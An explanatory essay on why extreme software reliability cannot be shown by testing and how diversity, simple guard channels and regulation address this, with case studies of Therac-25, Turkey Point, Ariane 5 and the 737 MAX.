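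Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated an even longer time. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour. At that rate, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

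### Why repairs do not shorten the wait

Developers repair a program each time it fails, so it should become more reliable as testing continues. Reliability growth models account for this improvement. An analyst records the times between failures, fits a curve to them and extrapolates to estimate how reliable the program has become.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed faults one at a time from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.0008 after the sixth. But a flight control program may read its inputs ten times a second, so to meet their target it must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to appear (the match with the earlier figure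 is a coincidence). For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that often cause failures tend to appear first. Once developers have removed them, the remaining faults take longer to find, and each repair improves the program less. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

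Most reliability growth models assume that every repair works, but a repair may introduce a new and more dangerous fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, which brings back the original problem. The models' estimates also hold only under the test conditions. An operating system that runs for months at one site may crash every week at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

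Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers had no way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. Combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers justify a higher level of reliability, but still not the level required. Later work supports them. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that scientists can justify only "relatively modest" reliability claims. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that prior testing cannot demonstrate failure rates low enough for avionics.

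### What testing can do for a reactor

Testing works much better for a system that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli showed this by varying how often a hypothetical system received an input, while keeping the time to test each input at a tenth of a second. Testing would take over a million years at ten inputs a second, but only 16 days at one input a month. They doubted that this would help much with the control systems they had in mind, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and someone has to decide whether each answer is correct.

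A reactor protection system does fit the favourable case, at least partly. It may wait for years between real demands, and engineers can simulate the demands much faster. Its requirement is also less extreme. If the probability of failure on demand is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 99% confidence that *p* is no worse than one in 10,000, testers need:

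(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* ≈ 46,000

The task force gives a figure of around 50,000. If each simulated event lasts five minutes, one test rig can finish 46,000 in 160 days.

The calculation is valid only if the demands are realistic. Testers have to draw them at random from the events the plant might experience, in proportion to how often each would occur, with temperatures and pressures changing as they would in a real accident. Testers looking for faults would instead concentrate on awkward cases. Nobody can stage thousands of real accidents, so the demands come from a plant simulator, which engineers also have to validate. The tests must not influence each other. The testers also need a way to recognise a wrong response, because a failure that nobody notices counts as a success.

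British engineers did this kind of testing before Sizewell B started up in 1995, as part of the independent checks on its computer-based protection system. They ran the system through many simulated plant events. Demonstrating the plant's whole claim of one failure in ten million demands would have taken 46 million failure-free tests. But the claim also relied on the system without computers, so tests could support the computer-based system's share and the other system had to provide the rest.

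Nuclear regulators become wary at about the point where testing stops being practical. The task force says assessors must treat any claim that a single software-based system has a failure probability below one in 10,000 "with extreme caution". The EPR companies originally claimed one in 100,000. Testing that claim to 99% confidence, at five minutes per event, would occupy one rig for more than four years, and a mistake in the simulator would undermine the result however many tests they ran. The task force prefers to keep reliability claims low for complex control systems and rely on simpler protection systems for the necessary safety.

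### Can a good process replace the number?

Aviation cannot accept a one-in-10,000 chance of failure. Its target is a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but testing can support a rate of perhaps 10⁻⁵, so evidence about how the developers worked has to make up the difference. However, nobody has a formula for converting 71 completed objectives into a failure rate.

Regulators avoid the contradiction by excluding software faults from the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil aircraft, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Manufacturers calculate the probability of hardware failures, and for software they meet the DO-178C objectives instead. Littlewood and Strigini found this unreasonable. Even if a flight computer's hardware fails only once in a billion hours, nobody can know how often the computer fails without knowing how often its software does.

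Process evidence has one great advantage over testing, which is that a reviewer can find a fault by reading, without waiting for the conditions that trigger it, even if those conditions occur once in 5,000 years. But nobody knows how many faults reviewers miss. Nevalainen and colleagues, who helped develop a method for approving software in Finnish plants, accept that conforming to standards does not guarantee safety, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

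Defenders of the aviation approach can point to its service record. Bloomfield and Rushby find no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification, which they consider notable because the methods are quite elementary, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof.

As a rough estimate, 20,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year accumulate 1.5 billion hours in 25 years. If software that violated its requirements caused no accident in that time, the formula *t* = 3.0/*r* gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is close to the target. That would be strong evidence that the industry's methods have been good enough on average.

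The fleet-wide average is much weaker evidence about the next aircraft, because it covers many manufacturers and many programs, most of them older and smaller than the new one. A single type with 1,000 aircraft accumulates 3 million hours a year and would need 1,000 years to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The count also leaves out software failures that the crew or a backup dealt with in time, and accidents caused by bad requirements.

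Nuclear regulators have strict rules for using operating history as evidence. The task force accepts a product's history only if the new installation uses the same functions with the same ranges of inputs, and if the records show which version was running. Even then, the history counts as extra testing and doesn't prove that the design is good. A protection system that has not been called on in ten years has hardly any history of this kind. Swedish plants rely more heavily on operating experience. Guerra and colleagues report that it is the most important part of the justification for a bought-in device at the plant whose staff they interviewed. They also report that operators may first install a new device where safety does not depend on it, so that it can build up a record.

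### Betting on no faults at all

Another response is that reviewers look for faults, so perhaps they should estimate the probability that none remain instead of the failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) address how to judge such estimates in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*.

Suppose that assessors study the process evidence for a flight control program and put the probability that it has no dangerous fault at 90%. A program without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs, so the fleet has at least a 90% chance of getting through its entire life without a catastrophic software failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculated about the same chance for 1,000 aircraft meeting the 10⁻⁹ target over 30 years. People might plausibly make the 90% judgement after reading the code, but no test could show that the software meets the 10⁻⁹ target.

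Flying without failures then strengthens the case much faster than it otherwise would. If the fleet has flown for five years without a software failure, an assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of five more such years at 50%. An assessor who began with a 90% probability of no dangerous faults can put it at 97% or higher, no matter how often the program would fail if it did have such faults.

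This is Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. The result describes what the assessor is entitled to believe. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes this belief from the system's actual chance of failure, which will generally remain unknown.

The argument depends on the initial 90%, which is its weakest part. Nobody can directly observe that a large program has no faults. Assessors could count how many earlier programs that met the same standard turned out to have dangerous faults, but few such programs exist, and a new one may be more complicated than any of them. An aircraft also has several critical programs. If it has ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of being free of dangerous faults, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are. For that chance to reach 90%, each program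 would need about a 99% chance of being free of them.

The assessors also have to decide what counts as a fault. For the figure to be meaningful to passengers, they must include mistakes in the requirements, which means they need evidence about the hazard analysis as well as the code. Most DO-178C objectives concern whether the software meets its requirements, so completing all 71 is much stronger evidence that the code is right than that the requirements are.

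## Do backups and separately written versions protect against software faults?

Designers who cannot show that a program is reliable enough can avoid relying on it alone. Engineers have long used spare parts to protect against hardware failures, and since the 1970s they have tried several ways of adapting the idea to software.

### Three computers with one mistake

Suppose an aircraft has three identical flight computers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down during a flight. A voting circuit compares their outputs and uses whichever answer at least two give, so the system fails only if two computers break down on the same flight. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or one flight in 33 million.

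Now suppose that the computers work perfectly but their program contains a mistake, and that the conditions that trigger it arise on one flight in 10,000. All three computers calculate the same wrong answer, and the voting circuit passes it on because there is no disagreement. The chance of failure is still 1 in 10,000, and a fourth computer would not change it. (The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after the same software error shut down both its main guidance unit and the identical backup.)

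Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate channels fail. A channel is a set of equipment that can do the safety job by itself. The cause may also be a power supply, or a technician who calibrates every channel wrongly. Dorman (2022), then head of staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that reactor engineers have worried about such failures since the mid-1960s. He considered them less of a concern with analogue equipment, which contains no software and cannot combine as many functions.

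### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the program for each channel. In N-version programming, separate teams write *N* programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters hoped this would save money as well as improve safety. If the versions failed independently, each could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. Testers could also run huge numbers of cases without working out the right answers, because they would only check that the versions agreed. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

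All of this depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, 9 in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it was accepted. The sets differed so that no single set could filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

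Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. On the same assumption, the programs' individual failure rates imply less than one case in which three or more fail together, but there were 704. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

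Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero (the cosine of 0.1° is 0.9999985), so a computer working to limited precision can treat different angles as equal. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle they form could be 180° as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, and found no fault in the specification.

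The universities were not the explanation either. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together in 325 cases.

The programmers were students, and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, which may limit how widely the result applies. Knight and Leveson replied that many of the students had already worked as professional programmers, and that the program by the one with the most experience of similar systems shared several faults with the others. They accepted that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

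Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of the same program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made versions cheap enough for people to start experimenting again, though models may also make the same mistakes as each other.

### Hard for everyone

Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying each other because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee modeled this statistically in the 1980s. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail on it too.

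Take two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail on the same demand with a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. Suppose instead that 1% of demands are hard and the rest are easy. Each channel handles every easy demand correctly and fails on a tenth of the hard ones. Each still fails once in 1,000 demands overall, because 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But both fail with a probability of:

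0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the independent figure. Whenever the first channel fails, the demand must be a hard one, so the second channel also fails one time in ten. The second channel still makes the system ten times more reliable than one channel alone, which may be worth the cost, but it would be wrong to claim the thousandfold improvement that independent failures would give.

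The general formula has a correction for this:

probability that both fail = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + covariance

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two channels' failure probabilities, and the covariance measures how much the same demands tend to be hard for both. It is zero if difficulty for one channel is unrelated to difficulty for the other, and negative if demands that are hard for one are easy for the other. When it is negative, both channels fail together less often than independent channels would. So it makes sense to give the teams different methods, in the hope that they will find different things hard.

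However, nobody can look up the covariance for a particular pair of programs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability flight control needs. Having two versions does not shorten testing either, because showing that they rarely fail together takes as many test demands as showing that a single program rarely fails.

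### Making channels differ on purpose

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software accepts diversity, meaning doing the same safety job in deliberately different ways, but does not let designers assume that it works. It lists fifteen ways to make channels differ, including separate teams, languages, compilers, operating systems and hardware. It puts particular weight on functional diversity, in which channels measure different physical quantities. For example, one channel might shut the reactor down on high temperature and another on high pressure. The two channels then use different calculations, so a programming or specification error in one need not appear in the other.

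Shared parts can undo much of the benefit. Two channels with different application programs may run on the same operating system, or use the same model of "smart" sensor, which also contains software. The task force calls total independence extremely hard, and usually impossible, to demonstrate. It does not let designers use diversity to make up for poor evidence about each channel. A designer may not combine four computer systems that each fail one time in ten and claim the reliability of a single system that fails one time in 10,000. If a plant needs two diverse systems and one uses a computer, the task force recommends considering a simple system without a computer for the other.

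Airbus used separately written programs early. On the A310, two such programs control the slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing at low speed. Knight and Leveson write that the programs run on different microprocessors, and that the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough. The crew can land safely without the system, so the computers only have to detect that something is wrong, not work out which program is right.

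The later A320 depends more on its flight computers, and it uses two kinds for pitch and roll, with different processors and different software. Each computer also has one channel that issues commands and another, separately programmed, that checks them. Boeing's 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three different types of processor. All of them run the same source code, built with different compilers. The different processors and compilers protect against a fault in any one of them, but a mistake in the source code would affect all nine processors, so Boeing depends more heavily on checking that code.

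Service experience favours diversity, though it cannot show how much each difference contributed. Littlewood and Rushby wrote in 2012 that the Airbus fleets had flown enormous distances with apparently no critical failure where the company had used diversity. They note one accident outside this record, involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The cause was a poor method for rejecting false spikes in data about the wing's angle to the airflow, and the software for this had no diverse backup. Even very different flight control programs may both act on the same bad data.

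### How American nuclear policy changed

The NRC has had a policy on digital common-cause failure since 1993, and the 1993 version had four parts. An applicant had to assess the plant's defences and then analyse each possible common failure together with every event in the plant's accident analysis. If a failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different function. The main control room also needed independent displays and controls so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand.

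Under this policy, a plant needed the diverse means even if the common failure would add very little to the risk of an accident. In August 2022, Dorman asked the commissioners for a "risk-informed" alternative, which would let applicants base the amount of protection on the size of the risk. He argued in his paper, SECY-22-0076, that design methods and risk analysis had matured enough to allow this.

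The commissioners approved the change with edits in May 2023, and Veil (2023) sent the new text to NRC staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Applicants may now show that a common failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated, or that it is not significant for risk. If they can show neither, they must still provide a diverse means of dealing with the failure. This can be automatic or manual if it acts in time, and the system used need not be of the highest safety class if it is good enough for the job.

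The commissioners allowed more flexibility in the control room than their staff wanted. The industry's trade body had asked for that flexibility, and Dorman had opposed it because operators would have no way to act if the digital system failed and disabled their controls. The final policy keeps the requirement but lets an applicant propose another approach if the plant would be equally safe. The staff's instructions for applying the policy are in the ninth revision of NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (May 2024).

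Even under the new policy, Dorman wrote, there was too little experience to estimate reliably how likely a common failure is. His staff would therefore accept pessimistic calculations. An analyst might, for example, assume that all channels fail together on one demand in 1,000 and calculate how much that adds to the chance of damage to the reactor core. The staff would not accept a claim that better design had made the common failure of a highly safety-significant system less likely by a calculated amount.

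American and European regulators still differ on whether backup systems should use computers. Since 1993, the NRC has not required the control room's diverse controls to be hard-wired, so a second computer system may provide them. The task force prefers to avoid computers where possible, and British regulators had a non-computerized safety system added to the EPR reactor design.

### The guard

A second version does the same difficult job as the first. A guard is a simple, strongly assured component whose only job is to monitor the complex one and override it when a safety limit is reached. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where producing an answer is hard but checking it is easier. They think a guard can improve both safety and confidence in the evidence for safety, whereas a second version probably improves safety more than it improves confidence.

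Medical devices often have safeguards that contain no software. In a radiotherapy machine, a hardware interlock can be a switch that closes only when a metal target is in the beam's path, wired so that the high-power beam cannot start while the switch is open, whatever the software commands. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, relied on software for checks that an earlier model had also made in hardware. Littlewood and Rushby note that some heart pacemakers and defibrillators have a "safety core" made purely of hardware that backs up the more complex main system.

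In an imaginary reactor, a complex program adjusts the power to match demand for electricity, taking account of fuel age, pump speeds and much else. The fuel may be damaged if the coolant reaches 350 °C. A guard with its own thermometer compares the coolant temperature with a fixed limit many times a second. If the reading exceeds the limit, the guard cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction, and the complex program cannot lift them again. An operator has to reset the guard after finding out what happened.

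The limit has to be lower than 350 °C, because the coolant goes on heating up while the guard responds. If the temperature can rise by 2 °C a second, and the guard needs half a second to respond and the rods three seconds to fall, the coolant may heat up by another 7 °C. The thermometer may also read 3 °C too low. The highest safe limit is therefore:

350 − 7 − 3 = 340 °C

If the reactor normally runs at 320 °C, there is enough room for ordinary variation without false alarms. But if the temperature could rise by 10 °C a second, the coolant could heat up by 35 °C before the rods stopped it. The limit would then have to be 312 °C, and the guard would shut down the reactor during normal operation. The designers would need a faster guard or a reactor that heats up more slowly.

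The guard's program does not use data on electricity demand or fuel age, and it may be short enough for engineers to check completely. Bloomfield and Rushby call the region in which a system stays safe a "viability domain", and observe that a few external measurements are often enough to tell whether the system is inside it. Similarly, a vet can learn a good deal about an animal's health from its temperature, pulse and breathing rate without tracking the chemistry inside its cells.

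### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

Simplicity also gives engineers a number that they can multiply. Littlewood and Rushby considered a system with a complex channel A and a simple channel B, either of which can bring about the safe state. They call B "perfect" if it never fails on any demand. Their result is:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *q*<sub>B</sub>

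Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails on a demand, and *q*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

In the proof, the system is safe if either A works or B is perfect, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B always fails when A does. For given values of *p*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>, A's failure does not make B's imperfection more likely, because B either has a fault or doesn't, and that is the same on every demand, hard or easy. The covariance that spoils the calculation for two ordinary channels therefore does not appear.

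For example, if A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. B's failure rate can't be used in place of the chance that it is imperfect. A channel that fails on 1% of demands is certainly imperfect, so its *q*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is no lower than A's own failure rate.

The idea came from Sizewell B. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim they were all correct. The system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could reasonably argue that its design contained no mistakes.

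Real assessors do not know either number for certain, and this lets some dependence back in. If they see A fail in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and then they should doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* for mistakes that affect both channels:

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *q*<sub>B</sub>

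They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for *C*. With the figures above, the bound becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one demand in 50,000. Improving B can lower the bound only to one in 100,000, even if B is certain to be perfect. The combined claim for Sizewell B was one in ten million, which the formula supports only if assessors accept a value of *C* at least a hundred times smaller. Littlewood and Rushby thought 10⁻⁷ might be defensible for such a system, but that value alone equals the whole claim and leaves no allowance for either channel's own faults.

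Evidence for a small *q*<sub>B</sub> comes from a precise specification, mathematical proof and testing. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if testing ever reveals a fault in B, the claim of perfection is no longer valid and developers must replace the whole channel. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

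### Where a guard will not work

A guard can only enforce a limit on something it can measure. A radiotherapy machine, for example, can measure the radiation it delivers and stop at a maximum. But if a clerk has loaded another patient's treatment plan, the dose may be normal for the machine and wrong for the patient, and no sensor in the beam can detect the error. A guard also needs readings that do not come through the complex channel, because a fault there may hide the danger.

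A backup also needs enough time to act, including when it is a person. The NRC accepts manual action only "within an acceptable timeframe". An operator may be a good backup with half an hour to start a pump, but not with two seconds.

Finally, a guard needs a safe state to switch to. For a reactor that state is shutdown, so its designers can let any one of several channels trigger it. Each added channel makes a missed shutdown less likely and a false one more likely. If two channels each cause a false shutdown once in ten years, the plant will have one about every five years. False alarms matter more in flight, so Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to include unwanted actions before applying it to the monitored systems proposed for aircraft.

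An aircraft's guard usually has to hand control to a system that can keep the aircraft flying, such as a second computer with simpler control rules. This fallback needs nearly the same level of assurance as the guard. It may go unused for years and then take over in bad weather, with a crew who have rarely flown with it outside a simulator.

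## What do the accidents and recalls show?

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had no independent guard to stop its beam when the software went wrong. It is known to have overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had sold only eleven of the machines.

### A correction typed too quickly

The machine treated shallow tumours by spreading a weak electron beam over the skin, and deeper ones by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path.

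In March 1986, a Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back up and corrected it. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain why this was dangerous. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and because of a programming mistake it looked for corrections only at the start of that time. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, so the part of the program that set the beam missed it. The part that positioned the turntable registered the correction, and the program never checked that the two agreed.

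The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a dose reading that was far too low. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. He died five months later. In April the same thing happened to another patient at the clinic, who died within three weeks.

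After the first accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but did not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that typing speed was the cause. The physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will.

It is hard to say whether the software met its specification. Leveson and Turner found that one person had written it over several years with very little documentation, and an FDA reviewer complained of an apparent lack of software specifications. The false assumption is clearer, because AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but gave no justification. If the analysis had allowed for software errors, AECL would have had to consider what else could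 stop the beam.

The older Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on it, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways. Its hardware circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

Fixing individual faults did not make the Therac-25 safe. After a 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, changed it and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, believed this, and did not suspect an overdose when a patient there developed strange burns. The hospital's second overdose, in January 1987, came from a different mistake. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter went up by one on each pass through the set-up routine, but it could not hold a number above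 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

Thirty years later, Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, observed that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### What medical device recalls add

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left something out or mishandled some state of the system. But recall records suggest that coding errors are common in medical devices.

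In 2010 the FDA announced a programme to improve infusion pumps. From 2005 to 2009 it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, and manufacturers had carried out 87 recalls. The agency found software defects, confusing controls, and mechanical and electrical failures, and thought many of the problems came from poor design. One software defect, "key bounce", made a pump register a single keystroke as several, so a nurse who typed 10 might get 100. Key bounce is clearly a defect, even without a better hazard analysis, but a pump with confusing controls can do exactly what its specification says and still lead a tired nurse to enter the wrong dose.

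*Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh et al., 2013) examined 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and attributed 1,210 of them, almost 23%, to computer failures. It attributed nearly two-thirds of those, or roughly 15% of all recalls, to software, and the rest to components such as circuit boards and batteries. An earlier FDA study attributed 7.7% of recalls from 1992 to 1998 to software, though the two studies classified recalls differently. Both predate the spread of devices that use AI, some of which have since been recalled.

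Recalls show that many defects get through the manufacturers' checks, which is useful to know in a field where few accidents get as thorough an investigation as a plane crash does. But these figures don't measure how dangerous medical software is. A manufacturer may recall a device before it harms anyone, and one recall can cover ten devices or 100,000. An adverse event report also doesn't prove that the device caused the injury.

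### The self-test that blocked the pumps

Nuclear plants have had verification failures too. In 1991, the Turkey Point plant in Florida installed four computerized emergency load sequencers, two for each reactor. If a pipe breaks and a reactor begins to lose its cooling water, a sequencer starts the emergency pumps one after another, because starting them all together could overload the power supply.

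The new sequencers could test themselves. In automatic mode, they ran through a cycle of simulated emergencies that took about 16 hours, with a blocking signal to keep the real pumps from starting. If a real emergency signal arrived, the sequencer was supposed to stop the test and clear the blocking signal.

In November 1994, during a test of one reactor's safety systems, a pump belonging to the other reactor did not start. *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), a report by the plant's owner that the NRC published, explains why. In five of the simulated emergencies used to test the sequencers, a real signal that arrived more than 15 seconds into the test stopped the test but also kept the blocking signal on. Each of these five tests lasted about an hour, so in automatic mode a sequencer was unreliable for about five hours out of every 16. All four sequencers had the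 same defect.

This software did not meet its specification. In *Reply to Notice of Violation*, Goldberg (1995) wrote for the owner that the specification had required a test to end automatically and the sequencer to process the real signal. The designer and an independent verifier had both missed how the test logic interacted with the rest. Testers had tried real signals during some of the simulated emergencies but not all of them. Goldberg admitted that the large verification programme had given "a false confidence".

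The false assumption was that a self-test could not interfere with the function it was testing. Outside consultants concluded that the verification plan had relied almost entirely on testing, and that more analysis of the requirements and design would probably have found the flaw. The owner had also had some warning from a notice about a self-test problem at another plant, but NRC inspectors described its response as "narrow in scope".

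Further checks found two timing faults that ordinary testing would have been unlikely to reveal. One could prevent a pump that sprays water inside the reactor building from starting automatically, but only if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. If the signal were equally likely to arrive at any time in a two-minute period, it would fall in that window once in 2,000 times.

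None of these faults hurt anyone. The owner estimated that the self-test defect had raised the risk of reactor core damage by only about 3%, partly because operators could start the pumps by hand. They would have had about four minutes to do this after the largest pipe break, and the slowest crew in the relevant simulator exercises took three minutes and 15 seconds.

### Why reactors produce so little failure data

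The sequencers received only four real demands between 1991 and the discovery of the defect, and none came from an accident that required the emergency pumps to protect the plant. One followed a hurricane that cut off outside power. In three of the four, the automatic self-test was off, so the defect could not appear. In the other, in 1994, one pump failed to start. Staff could not reproduce the failure and recorded it as intermittent. They could reproduce it at will once they knew about the defect.

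Even if the self-test had been running every time, four demands would have been too few. A sequencer in automatic mode had a one in four chance of ignoring a signal from its own reactor. The chance of getting through four such demands without a failure is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. More generally, if a protection system succeeds on four demands out of four, the most that engineers can say with 95% confidence is that its probability of failure on demand is below:

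1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Nuclear engineers want to claim a failure probability of about one in 10,000. The supplier had sold this sequencer to only one utility, so records from other plants could not help. A clean nuclear record is therefore much weaker evidence that protection software is reliable than a clean record over millions of flights is for an autopilot.

### The function that Ariane 5 did not need

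The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited, in June 1996. Its guidance software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4 and included a function that calculated the guidance unit's orientation before launch. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could quickly resume a countdown that stopped at the last moment. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the function in flight, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

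Ariane 5's software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, found that engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left this variable unprotected and believed it had a large safety margin.

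The specification required the processor to report the failure and shut down after any such error. The backup unit did so first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

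The supplier had followed its specification, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. The instruction to shut down rested on another false assumption, that any error would be a random hardware failure, which a healthy backup could handle. Lions recommended that engineers instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

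Engineers could have exposed the problem on the ground by feeding the real guidance unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project had planned to include the units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it dropped that plan and simulated them in software instead.

### How the 737 MAX function outgrew its analysis

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. In some manoeuvres near a stall, this made the controls feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

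The first version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) were high. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing found that MCAS was also needed at low speed, where g-forces are normal and the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had countered it.

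Once Boeing removed the g-force condition, a single false reading could trigger MCAS, because it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing relied on its earlier judgement that an unwanted activation in normal flight would be a "major" failure, two grades below catastrophic, and did not redo the hazard analysis for the more powerful function. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, and some FAA specialists did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

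In its rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within a few seconds. But a failed sensor also sets off other warnings, including violent shaking of the control column, and Boeing had not tested these together with an MCAS activation in its simulator. In October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crash that also involved a false sensor reading killed 157 people.

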